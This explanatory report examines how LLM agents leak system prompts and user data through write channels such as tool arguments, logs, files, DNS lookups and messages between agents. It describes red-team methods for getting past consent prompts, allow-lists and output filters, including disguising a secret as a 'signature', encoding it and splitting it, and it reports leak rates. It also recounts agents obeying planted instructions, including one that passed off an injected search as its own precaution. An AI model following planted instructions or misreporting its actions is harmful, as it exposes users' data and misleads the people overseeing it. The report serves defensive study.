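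Pearcy's tool also sent its arguments to an outside web address. The published example sent the conversation, the model's reasoning and the model's name. It didn't send the system prompt, but the same code could have sent that too.

The app asked for consent before running the addition tool. Pearcy changed the tool's description to instruct the model to create a file if the user declined, and then declined. The model created the file with a tool from a different server, and the app did not ask for consent again.

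Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, used parameter names in a direct attack. They wrote a system prompt for a fictional bank's assistant so they could check whether the extracted text was correct. As the user, they then entered the definition of a made-up function with a parameter for the system prompt. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models all filled it in with the bank's prompt. The test supports Pearcy's finding that a parameter name can draw out the real prompt, but it did not involve an outsider. GPT-4o also printed the function call in its reply without trying to run it, so its test did not involve a write channel.

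There is some evidence, but not much, that *indirect* injection can leak a system prompt. Pearcy's tool counts as indirect because its maker controlled text that the model read while doing a sum for somebody else. The best controlled evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a request on a web page led agents to type parts of their prompts into the page. In both cases the researchers attacked their own set-ups, not those of an unsuspecting company.

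High success rates for other injections can't substitute for measurements of extraction. Nayan and colleagues note that an attack that overrides an application's instructions may not be able to extract them. A model that logs a user's request 99 percent of the time might still refuse to log its system prompt. Direct attacks have a much longer record. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* lists more than two dozen models that leaked a secret under a single technique based on paraphrasing.

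### Logs as an exit and as an entrance

An ordinary log can also leak data, even to an attacker who has no access to it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrated this with a mock tool for checking the identity of bank customers. The tool combined a customer's passport and financial details with material from the internet, where an attacker had planted instructions. These instructions made the model include an image in its reply using Markdown, a simple formatting language that can display a picture from its web address. The address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the customer's details.

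A second model checked the reply, flagged it as malicious and blocked it, so the image never loaded in the application. But the reply was still in the log, and the flag gave a developer a reason to look at the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. The viewer displayed the reply as Markdown and loaded the image, and the request for the image sent the customer's details to the attacker.

PromptArmor reported the problem in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the case in December as not applicable, before OpenAI had seen the report. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor published its findings, and said a fix was under way.

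In an attack on ChatGPT, the attacker read the user's data from a log. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that ChatGPT would open pages on certain trusted domains even when its context contained untrusted text. One of these was windows.net, where anyone can create a storage account with Microsoft's Azure service and inspect the log of requests to it. If ChatGPT requested a URL there that included part of the user's chat history, the attacker could read that part in the log.

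Logs can also carry an attacker's instructions in, which is a different problem from carrying data out. When an application fails, its error message usually includes the input that caused the failure. So a person with no special access can get an instruction into a company's log by typing it into a form that then fails. If the company uses a model to read its logs, the model reads the instruction too.

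*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that could read cloud logs and run commands. Shah planted commands in 32 log entries and similar records, added 10 harmless ones, and ran each five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. When the system prompt told the agents to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 percent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the agents were told not to carry out fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30 percent and the other models' rates were below 2 percent.

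Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials with the harmless records, which included old incident reports of completed repairs. Much of its vulnerability therefore came from a general tendency to carry out whatever a log describes. These figures don't measure how often data leaked, because stealing data was only one of five goals among the planted commands.

Attackers can also plant instructions for a language model in the logs that security teams use to look for intruders. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks. The attacks tried to hide an intruder's activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average across three commercial models. Attacks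 that spread the instruction over several entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time.

An attacker can combine the two directions by sending an instruction in through an error message and getting the data out through another tool. Limiting who can read the logs doesn't keep the instruction from the debugging agent, which is one of the permitted readers. To limit the risk, a company has to restrict what the agent can do. Shah recommends giving such agents read-only tools where possible and having a person approve any command that changes something.

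### Logs that store the prompt anyway

A log can expose a system prompt without anybody attacking the model. An application typically sends the system prompt with each request, so a log of complete requests contains a copy in every entry, along with the user's messages and any records the software fetched. In the lamp shop, the contractor who looks after the log dashboard could read all of it. Someone who breaks into the logging service or finds an old backup gets the same text. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists a form of exfiltration in which sensitive data is written to logs that attackers later access.

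*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) observes that one request can set off several tool calls whose intermediate results are hard to see. Developers therefore add detailed logs, temporary caches and stack traces (records of what a program was doing when it failed) to find out what went wrong. Passwords from configuration files and private values from the program can end up in any of these. A reviewer who looks only for code that sends data out can miss the problem, because the server may contain no such code.

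An agent can also spread secrets by following its instructions too literally. *MCPHunt* (2026) tests for this with honest users and no attacker. It places canaries that look like real credentials in an agent's workspace and gives the agent ordinary tasks across eight MCP servers. It then records whether the agent reads a canary in one place and writes it somewhere with different readers, two steps that can each be harmless alone. The test separates tasks that required an exact copy from those where the agent could have left the credential out, such as summaries.

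To help detect attacks, however, Pearcy recommends the highest available level of logging, so that a company can notice a tool with a suspicious parameter name. But a log that records the full arguments of a call to such a tool also keeps a copy of the stolen conversation or prompt. Recording the tool's name, the parameter names and the length of each value would be enough to spot the tool.

### Two ways to read a file

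When a model writes data to a file, an attacker may be able to open the file and read it. The data may also reach the attacker when another program opens the file and contacts an address that the model wrote in it.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one such leak in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker posted an issue containing planted instructions on a user's public project. The user then asked an agent to look at the project's open issues. The agent's access token also covered the user's private projects. The agent followed the planted instructions, read the private projects and proposed a change to the public project's README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. The proposed text was publicly visible and contained private information.

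The agent used one token to move text from a place with few readers to a place everyone could read, because the token was valid for both. The leak needed no outside server or unusual file permissions. According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, GitHub acknowledged this kind of attack but said it needed an architectural solution rather than a patch. Users would have to limit each session's token to the projects that session needs.

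The second read path works even if the file never leaves the victim's computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an example in Cursor. Cursor's agent can write JSON files, which hold structured data as text. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes the structure the file should have. Before version 0.51.0, Cursor downloaded such schemas by default to check files against them.

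A prompt-injected agent in Cursor could write a JSON file with a schema address on the attacker's server and put confidential data in that address. Cursor would then request the schema without asking the user, which sent the data to the attacker. The file's other contents didn't matter, and the attacker never had to see the file. The entry rates the flaw as medium, at 5.9 out of 10, and assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded.

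The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that researchers had also used the schema route in Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code. Anthropic responded with a security warning for Claude Code. Restricting who can open the file would have prevented the GitHub leak but not the leaks in these tools. To prevent those, the software has to stop fetching addresses that the model wrote.

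### Actions that trigger an outside request

In the schema attack, saving a file had the side effect of sending a request to the attacker's server. Two disclosures from 2026 describe business assistants whose ordinary actions led to such requests.

The first concerned Agentforce, the AI agents that Salesforce sells with its software for managing customers. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Zenity called SalesBleed. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce turns each entry into a record. The attacker put instructions in the form. When an agent later processed the record during its normal work, it looked up company names and deal sizes in other records and sent them out. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything.

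The data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. A domain's owner can run the server that handles lookups for names within it. If the first part of a name is confidential text, looking up the name sends that text to the owner, even if no web page loads. A full domain name can be up to 253 characters long, which is enough to hold a company's name and the size of its deal.

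Salesforce had added an allow-list to remove untrusted addresses from the agent's output after an earlier Agentforce leak called ForcedLeak (The Hacker News, 2025). SalesBleed got around it. Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August. The fix changed how addresses are handled, so outsiders' text presumably still reaches the agent through the form, because the agent needs that text to process new customers.

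An agent with an email tool can send data directly to an attacker. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, a malicious entry in a Google Form made a sales agent email customer records from Salesforce to the attacker. A guardrail based on a language model failed to stop it.

The second disclosure concerned Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's products. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide to organising work, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to sort out some Jira tickets. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo collects the tickets and related documents, adds their contents to a URL on the attacker's website and opens that URL with its tool for reading web pages. It does not ask for approval. The attacker then reads the tickets in the website's log.

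Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but this did not prevent the attack because Rovo could still use the tool for opening search results, which would open any address the model wrote. Rovo also displayed Markdown images from its own output, so an attacker would still have had a way to get data out if Atlassian had removed the tool.

PromptArmor reported both problems on 23 May. Atlassian replied with thanks and a case number, then sent nothing more for over two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. A user who reopened the chat afterwards would have found the suggested ticket updates but no trace of the request.

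## How often do these leaks succeed in tests, and how many does a check of the chat miss?

The attack on Rovo left no trace in the chat, but one demonstration can't show how often such attacks work or leave no trace there. Three studies from 2026 ran enough trials to estimate rates. They counted different things as leaks, so their percentages can't be averaged.

### An agent that summarised web pages

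Lan and colleagues at eBay built an agent that previews any web address in the conversation and adds the page's title, description and text to the context. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, and had a tool for sending web requests. Its context contained a made-up API key.

In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The researchers had planted an instruction on the page to send a web request containing the key, and had described the request as a required connectivity check. Their server recorded the requests it received.

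They put the instruction in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. The address led to the page either directly or through redirects, and they asked for the key either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

A request reached the server in 423 runs, or 88.1 percent. In 95 percent of those, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so someone who read only the replies would have caught about 21 of the 423 attacks.

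The instruction's position on the page made little difference, but its complexity mattered. A request arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction asked for the whole key at once, but in only 185 of 240 when it asked for four pieces.

The 88.1 percent counts any request that reached the server, whatever it contained. This hardly matters for the one-request attacks, since the first request contained sensitive text in 96.7 percent of runs. For the four-piece attacks, that share was only 26.3 percent. The paper reports a lower share, 15.8 percent, for the first three requests combined, which is impossible by its own definition because a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked in its first three. The one-request results are therefore more reliable.

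The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on clean pages, and it never contacted the server. This only weakly supports the conclusion that the planted instructions caused the requests, because the agent had no access to the server's address in those runs and was almost certain not to contact it.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker. The key was in plain view in the context, the system prompt described only the format of tool calls, and the software added the page's text without cleaning it. They still think larger models might do worse, because such models use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely, but they didn't test any larger models.

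### What agents pass to each other

Many applications now divide a task between several agents, and the messages between those agents are also write channels. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives a healthcare example in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with nothing confidential in it, but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record.

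To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task required only three. Two experts in each area decided which fields were necessary. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in a channel, word for word or in paraphrase.

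They ran each scenario on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent coordinated and another did the work. After excluding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces, each the full record of one run.

Software searched the traces for canaries and for known formats such as card numbers, and a small language model looked for paraphrases. On labelled samples, the system wrongly flagged about 5 percent of harmless passages and missed about 7 percent of leaks. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

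Sensitive fields leaked into the final output in 27.2 percent of traces, into the agents' shared memory in 46.7 percent and into messages between agents in 68.8 percent. In total, 68.9 percent of traces had a leak in at least one of these places.

In 41.7 percent of all traces in the paper, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. Leaks occurred somewhere in 68.9 percent of traces, so someone who checked only the final outputs would have missed about 60 percent of the leaking traces (41.7 divided by 68.9). The paper's statement that "output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations" is easy to misread because the 41.7 percent is a share of all traces, including those with no leak.

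The same calculation for each model gives very different results:

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output but internal leak | Share of leaking traces that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
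| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both places, but a check of its final outputs would have missed nearly nine in ten of its leaking traces. Such a check would have missed the largest share of leaking traces in the models whose final outputs leaked least.

Checking only outputs can also make a riskier design look safer. In the same scenarios, final outputs leaked in 43.2 percent of traces with one agent and 27.2 percent with two, so a company that looked only at outputs would conclude that adding an agent had improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that total exposure rose from 43.2 to 68.9 percent. Their comparison is weakened by counting only the final output for the single agent, which could also have leaked through tool arguments or logs.

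The researchers tested tool arguments and logs on a smaller set of 100 scenarios per model. Sensitive data appeared in tool arguments in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. The rates for logs were generally higher because the logs included the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, put sensitive data in tool arguments in 74 percent of scenarios and in logs in 85 percent. The software could also record the files that agents wrote, but the researchers did not measure leaks into files at scale.

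The agents mostly overshared on their own, so none of these rates measures theft. Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and attackers made little difference in the rest. Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3 percent of traces without an attack, 70.6 percent with a weak attacker and 66.3 percent with a strong one.

The paper's "attack success rate" of 79.9 percent is the share of attack scenarios in which any sensitive field leaked through any channel, so it includes many leaks that would probably have happened without the attack.

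The choice of scenarios also mattered. In a smaller test without attacks, messages between agents leaked in 28 to 35 percent of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main test to its attacks, but the main test's traces without an attack still had a rate of 69.3 percent, which contradicts this explanation. The smaller test's scenarios probably gave the agents less reason to share data.

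No outsider received the data in the tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues. They measured how agents share more than a task requires, which they distinguish from a breach, in which someone unauthorised gets the data. A medical record in a message between two agents becomes a breach only if such a person can read it, perhaps through stored messages or a compromised agent. Privacy law may still forbid the sharing, since some rules require organisations to limit even the internal use of personal data.

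### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim tested whether a planted instruction could make an agent send a secret to an outside address. The secret was a session token, and the agent's instructions forbade it to reveal the token to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted host. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent then either used a simulated tool to send data to an address or finished with a reply.

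The researchers paired each poisoned page with a clean one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent protected the token after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. Unlike the attack success rate in *AgentLeak*, this measure excludes leaks that would have happened anyway.

The first tests used ten plainly worded types of attack, including direct orders, instructions hidden in HTML and fake company policies. GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 10 percent of trials, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5 percent. On this evidence, the more capable models looked safer.

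The researchers then reworded the attack so that sending the token looked like routine data handling. In some versions, the page described the token as a signature, a configuration value or a required field. In others, the attacker's address resembled the trusted one. GPT-4o now leaked the token in 40 percent of 160 trials, and GPT-4o-mini in 62.5 percent.

Leak rates varied widely between the eight versions. GPT-4o leaked the token in every trial when the page called it a signature or a configuration value, and in none when the page called it an authentication field. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 85 percent of trials when it was called an authentication field and in none when it was called a configuration value. One version was a baseline without rewording, and neither model leaked the token in it. Excluding that version would raise GPT-4o's average to about 46 percent.

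A repeat of the GPT-4o test gave 31.9 percent instead of 40, so small differences between such averages mean little. Minor changes in wording had a much larger effect. Five paraphrases of the signature version had success rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent and averaging 52 percent. Rahman and Kim calculated that an attacker who tried three of the five at random would have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

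The researchers wrote 13 new pages that gave other reasons for including the token, and all 130 trials failed. When they instead changed only the name and purpose of the field in a page that already worked, the attack succeeded in 10 of 40 trials across four neutral names, such as a request number. An attacker who has one working page can therefore adapt it without understanding why it works.

The instruction to protect the token had little effect. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4o still didn't leak the token in any plainly worded attack, and its leak rate for reworded attacks rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, which is within the variation between runs. GPT-4o apparently didn't classify the reworded requests as disclosures, so a rule against disclosure hardly applied to them.

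Rewording also raised the rate for three of the four open models. Google's Gemma 2 9B went from 22 to 86.2 percent. Mistral 7B leaked in about a quarter of trials either way.

Rahman and Kim also tested qwen2.5:7b, the model that Lan and colleagues had used. It leaked in 10 percent of the plainly worded attacks and 62.5 percent of the reworded ones, compared with 88.1 percent in the eBay tests. The connectivity check in the eBay tests was closer to a reworded attack, which explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because Rahman and Kim's agent had a rule protecting the secret and could take only one action. A developer can't use these rates to predict how often the same model would leak in another application.

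### Why ChatGPT's result is hard to interpret

Rahman and Kim also tried the attack on the ChatGPT product, using their own account. They gave ChatGPT a made-up secret in the conversation and asked it to summarise pages they had put online. The secret didn't leak in any of 48 valid trials, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the leak rate on these pages goes up to 7.4 percent.

The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they don't know what prevented the leak. It may have used a different model from the one they tested through OpenAI's API, or a stricter system prompt. It may also have cleaned the pages or run a separate detector for injections. In one version of the attack, ChatGPT explicitly refused to disclose the secret, which suggests that it detected the request at least some of the time.

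The ChatGPT tests counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and they connected no outside services. ChatGPT may just have been good at keeping secrets out of its replies. In the eBay tests, a check of the replies would have missed 95 percent of successful attacks, so the ChatGPT result is weak evidence about write channels.

### How far have the rates fallen?

The models in all three studies date from 2024. Newer models resist planted instructions much better, but most of the public figures come from Anthropic. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 contained one score, for known attacks through connected services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks.

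In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent and a hundred attempts 63 percent. Rates for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92 percent.

An attacker who can send a hundred emails or tickets has much better odds than the single-attempt rate of 4.7 percent suggests. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, so some targets resisted even repeated attacks.

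Results also depend on what the agent is doing. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attack worked 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

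Later models did better on the same tests. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, compared two Claude models using figures from Anthropic's June system card, the safety report published with a model. With 200 attempts per coding scenario, attackers who adapted their wording had a success rate of 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.41 percent against Fable 5.

In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest agentic safety improvement was in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. On a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios.

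The rate fell by nearly two-thirds on the general test and by four-fifths in coding, compared with a model released only in May. Opus 4.5's 33.6 percent after ten attempts can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0 percent after 15, because the two figures come from different Gray Swan benchmarks. Anthropic also said in its June card for Sonnet 5 that it had assessed prompt injection partly on a new benchmark. The improvement since late 2025 is probably large, but we can't calculate its size from these numbers.

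Browser results have a similar problem. Anthropic earlier gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. The attacks succeeded 8 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards and 1.4 percent of the time with Anthropic's improved ones. Opus 5's result of zero successes is clearly better, but the older percentages count individual attacks and the newer result counts scenarios. The calculation that gives 7.4 percent for ChatGPT's 48 trials gives 2.9 percent for 129 scenarios, so a small risk could remain even if future attacks resemble those in the test.

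In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Newer models still fail sometimes. The security company Reco ran a simulated sales agent on Fable 5 and planted a fake internal note in a customer record. The system prompt told the model to treat such records as data and to flag any instructions in them. Fable 5 followed the note anyway and looked up another company's deals, which had nothing to do with the user's task. It told the user about the search, but presented it as its own sensible precaution. An attacker would still have needed a way to get the results out, such as the address lookups in the SalesBleed attack.

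One failure isn't enough to establish a rate. The published rates cover prompt injection in general rather than data theft, and they don't measure how often a successful attack left the final reply looking normal, so they don't show how many leaks a check of the chat would miss. The 95 percent and 60 percent figures for missed leaks come only from the older models.

### Planted instructions on the public web

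Laboratory rates measure how often attacks succeed after an agent reads a malicious instruction. An ordinary user's risk also depends on how often agents encounter such instructions, which seems to be rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

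Site operators had written about 81 percent of these instructions, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Another 18 percent were in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 220, or about 2 percent, were in visitors' comments and similar posts. These last two groups matter most to a company that lets its agents read only reputable sites, because they show that outsiders can place instructions on a site they don't control.

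Few of the instructions looked like attempts to steal data. Across all sources, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify automated visitors and 1,500 to influence a reputation. The ten most common templates were requests for things like random numbers, a story or a recommendation to visit another site, and none told the model to send data anywhere.

The search method limits what can be concluded from this. Because there were so many pages, the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and then checked the matches. A page that describes a secret as a signature doesn't need to contain any of these phrases, so the search was best at finding the blunt attacks that GPT-4o resisted and would probably have missed many of the disguised ones that worked.

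A web archive also leaves out private emails, support tickets and calendar invitations, which carried the instructions in many of the attacks security companies have demonstrated. Nobody has published a comparable count for these private messages. Thefts through them may go unnoticed, because a victim who receives the summary they asked for has little reason to check what else the agent sent.

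## Can a filter recognise confidential text in what the model writes?

Software can inspect everything a model writes, including text that users never check. A content filter scans text before it reaches a channel and blocks it, or masks part of it, if it appears to contain something confidential. The lamp shop could run one on each ticket description before the ticket system saves it.

A filter protects only the channel it is attached to. El Yagoubi and colleagues tried a standard output filter on scenarios without an attacker. Leaks in the final output fell from 48 percent to 1 percent, but leaks in the agents' messages and shared memory stayed at 31 percent because the filter didn't check them. In a separate test of 120 scenarios, the researchers filtered those internal channels, masking any sensitive field the task didn't require. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. Task completion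 also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share data.

### Looking for the exact text

The simplest filter uses exact matching. The developer gives it a list of secrets, or the whole system prompt, and it blocks any output that contains a secret or a long enough piece of the prompt. An attacker can't use instructions to make it ignore a match, as they might with a model.

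Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report the best results for this method in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an automated attacker try to extract them for up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. The attacker kept and reworded its most successful attempts. The other defences they tested individually, such as security rules in the prompt and screening of the user's input, all failed within 300 rounds. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter blocked replies containing parts of the system prompt.

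But Deep and colleagues also detected leaks by searching for exact text, so an encoded or reworded secret could pass the filter and still count as a success for the defence. The attacker used the same scores to choose which attacks to keep, so the selection did not favour attacks that encoded the secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their matching misses encoded and reworded leaks. They tested only chat replies, and most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

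Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a filter's success depended on the model whose output it checked. Their filter blocked any output that shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped nearly all extractions from Alpaca-7B, the smallest model, but more capable models could follow an attacker's instructions to alter the text in a reversible way. The researchers doubted that any filter could prevent extraction as models improved.

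Rewording defeats exact matching too. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) reports that translating or rewriting a hidden text can remove all exact overlap while still leaking much of its meaning. Models often reword confidential text even without an attacker. In the tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, 82 percent of the detected leaks were reworded, as when an agent wrote that an account balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of giving the figure.

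Exact matching can still catch some attacks that get past a model's own refusals. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested seven models on 46 system prompts that the models had refused to disclose when asked directly. Asking for the prompt in a structured format often worked more than 90 percent of the time, while encodings that changed the characters worked less often. A structured format usually leaves a password or key intact, so exact matching would probably catch many of the more successful attacks.

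### Decoding before matching

A filter can also try to undo common encodings before it looks for a match. Rahman and Kim tested both kinds of filter on GPT-4o, using planted instructions that asked for the session token in plain text or in one of five altered forms. They ran 20 trials of each.

| Test | No filter | Exact matching | Decoding, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and five expected encodings | 56.7% leaked | 50.0% leaked | 0% leaked |
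| Three encodings the filter was not built for | 33.3% leaked | 33.3% leaked | 33.3% leaked |

In the first test, the token leaked in 68 of 120 trials without a filter. Exact matching stopped all 8 plain-text leaks but none of the 60 encoded ones. The decoding filter stopped all 68, but Rahman and Kim point out that they had written it to reverse the same five encodings used in the test, so this result was close to guaranteed.

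In the second test, which is more informative, the decoding filter didn't stop any leaks. One of the three encodings leaked the token in every trial. The other two never did, even without a filter, because GPT-4o couldn't produce one of them correctly and didn't follow the instructions for the other. The 33.3 percent leak rate is therefore an average of 100, 0 and 0, and a different choice of encodings would have changed it. A more capable model could probably produce more of the encodings.

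The developer could add a decoder for the encoding that got through, but an attacker can then choose another. *LLM Censorship* (2023) proves more generally that a filter can't verify that an output is permissible without knowing which transformations the recipient can reverse. Decoding is still worthwhile against attackers who use a common encoding. A filter that decoded Base64 and compared the result with the system prompt would have caught the string in Ho's email field.

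### Keywords and entropy

Some filters look for signs of a secret without having a copy of it to match against. A keyword rule blocks text containing words such as "password" or "token", which often appear in or beside credentials. An entropy filter measures how varied a string's characters are, because keys and encoded text tend to look random.

The entropy of a string, in bits per character, is

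*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A string that repeats one letter has an entropy of zero. The sentence "the lamp arrived broken" scores 3.82, because it uses some letters and the space several times. Its Base64 version scores 4.52, because Base64 spreads the same text over a larger set of characters, including capitals and digits. A filter with a threshold of 4 would pass the sentence and block the encoded version.

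Some real secrets have low entropy scores. A string of digits can never score above log₂ 10, or 3.32, so that filter would miss a bank account number. *AssetHarvester* (2024) found low-entropy secrets that protect real databases and other resources, and tools that depend on entropy scores would miss these secrets.

Lan and colleagues tested the keyword filter and the entropy filter in 30 runs each, against a planted instruction that asked for the whole key and never changed to get around the filter. Nothing reached the attacker's server in either test, but this is little evidence of how well the filters work. Without a filter, the agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs. With the keyword filter, it tried in 7, and the filter blocked every attempt. With the entropy filter, it never tried, so the filter had nothing to block.

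A filter that checks finished requests shouldn't change how often an agent makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided high-entropy text because of the monitoring, but nothing in their description of the set-up indicates that the model knew about it. Their example key, "SECRET_API_KEY_12345", contains two of the keyword filter's patterns. Its entropy is 3.85, below the entropy filter's threshold of 4, so that filter would have let it through.

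### Splitting the secret

An attacker can also get past exact matching by having the model send a secret in pieces, so that no single write contains all of it. When Lan and colleagues asked for the key in four pieces instead of whole, the share of runs with sensitive text in the first request fell from 96.7 to 26.3 percent, though the attack also failed more often.

The paper defines a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but gives no results for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have obtained the whole key. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting the key gets past simple filters, although they ran their filters only on attacks that asked for the key in one request. The conclusion is plausible because their entropy filter, for example, ignored values of ten characters or fewer, and the pieces in their example were four characters long.

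A filter could keep a session's earlier writes and check them together, and Lan and colleagues recommend looking for links between requests. This would catch pieces of confidential text that arrive in order through one channel. The pieces would be harder to catch if the attacker spread them over several channels or sessions, or also encoded them. Rahman and Kim did not test splitting the text.

### A second model as the judge

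A language model can recognise a reworded secret that has no words in common with the original. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared a model judge with simpler detectors on 1,000 labelled passages:

| Detector | Leaks found | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for canaries | 8% | 0% |
| Canaries and known formats, such as card numbers | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
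| All three combined | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The judge's recall, the share of leaks it found, was more than five times that of the pattern-based detectors, mainly because most leaks were reworded. The false-alarm figures are less certain. Adding detectors normally can't reduce false alarms, and elsewhere the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent for the judge alone.

A developer can make the judge stricter or more lenient. On a smaller set of 200 passages, the strictest setting missed 2.8 percent of leaks and flagged 12.4 percent of harmless passages. The most lenient setting missed 21.3 percent of leaks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless passages. These passages mostly came from agents that overshared in ordinary language, so the results may not apply to attackers who try to deceive the judge.

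A judge can also look for the attack before the model writes anything. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o-mini check web pages for instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged the reworded attack pages in all 80 trials and flagged no clean pages. It also flagged the pages that used unexpected encodings in all 30 trials, because the instruction to send the secret was still readable on the page.

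The 80 trials used only eight versions of the attack, and the detector's instructions described the kind of behaviour to look for. Rahman and Kim therefore call the result an upper bound. They didn't test pages written to hide the attack from the detector.

Claude Code uses a judge to decide whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so text planted in a page can't reach it directly. In figures from March 2026, it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, many of them obfuscated, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The first of its two stages missed 1.8 percent of the attempts, but would have blocked 8.5 percent of the real calls.

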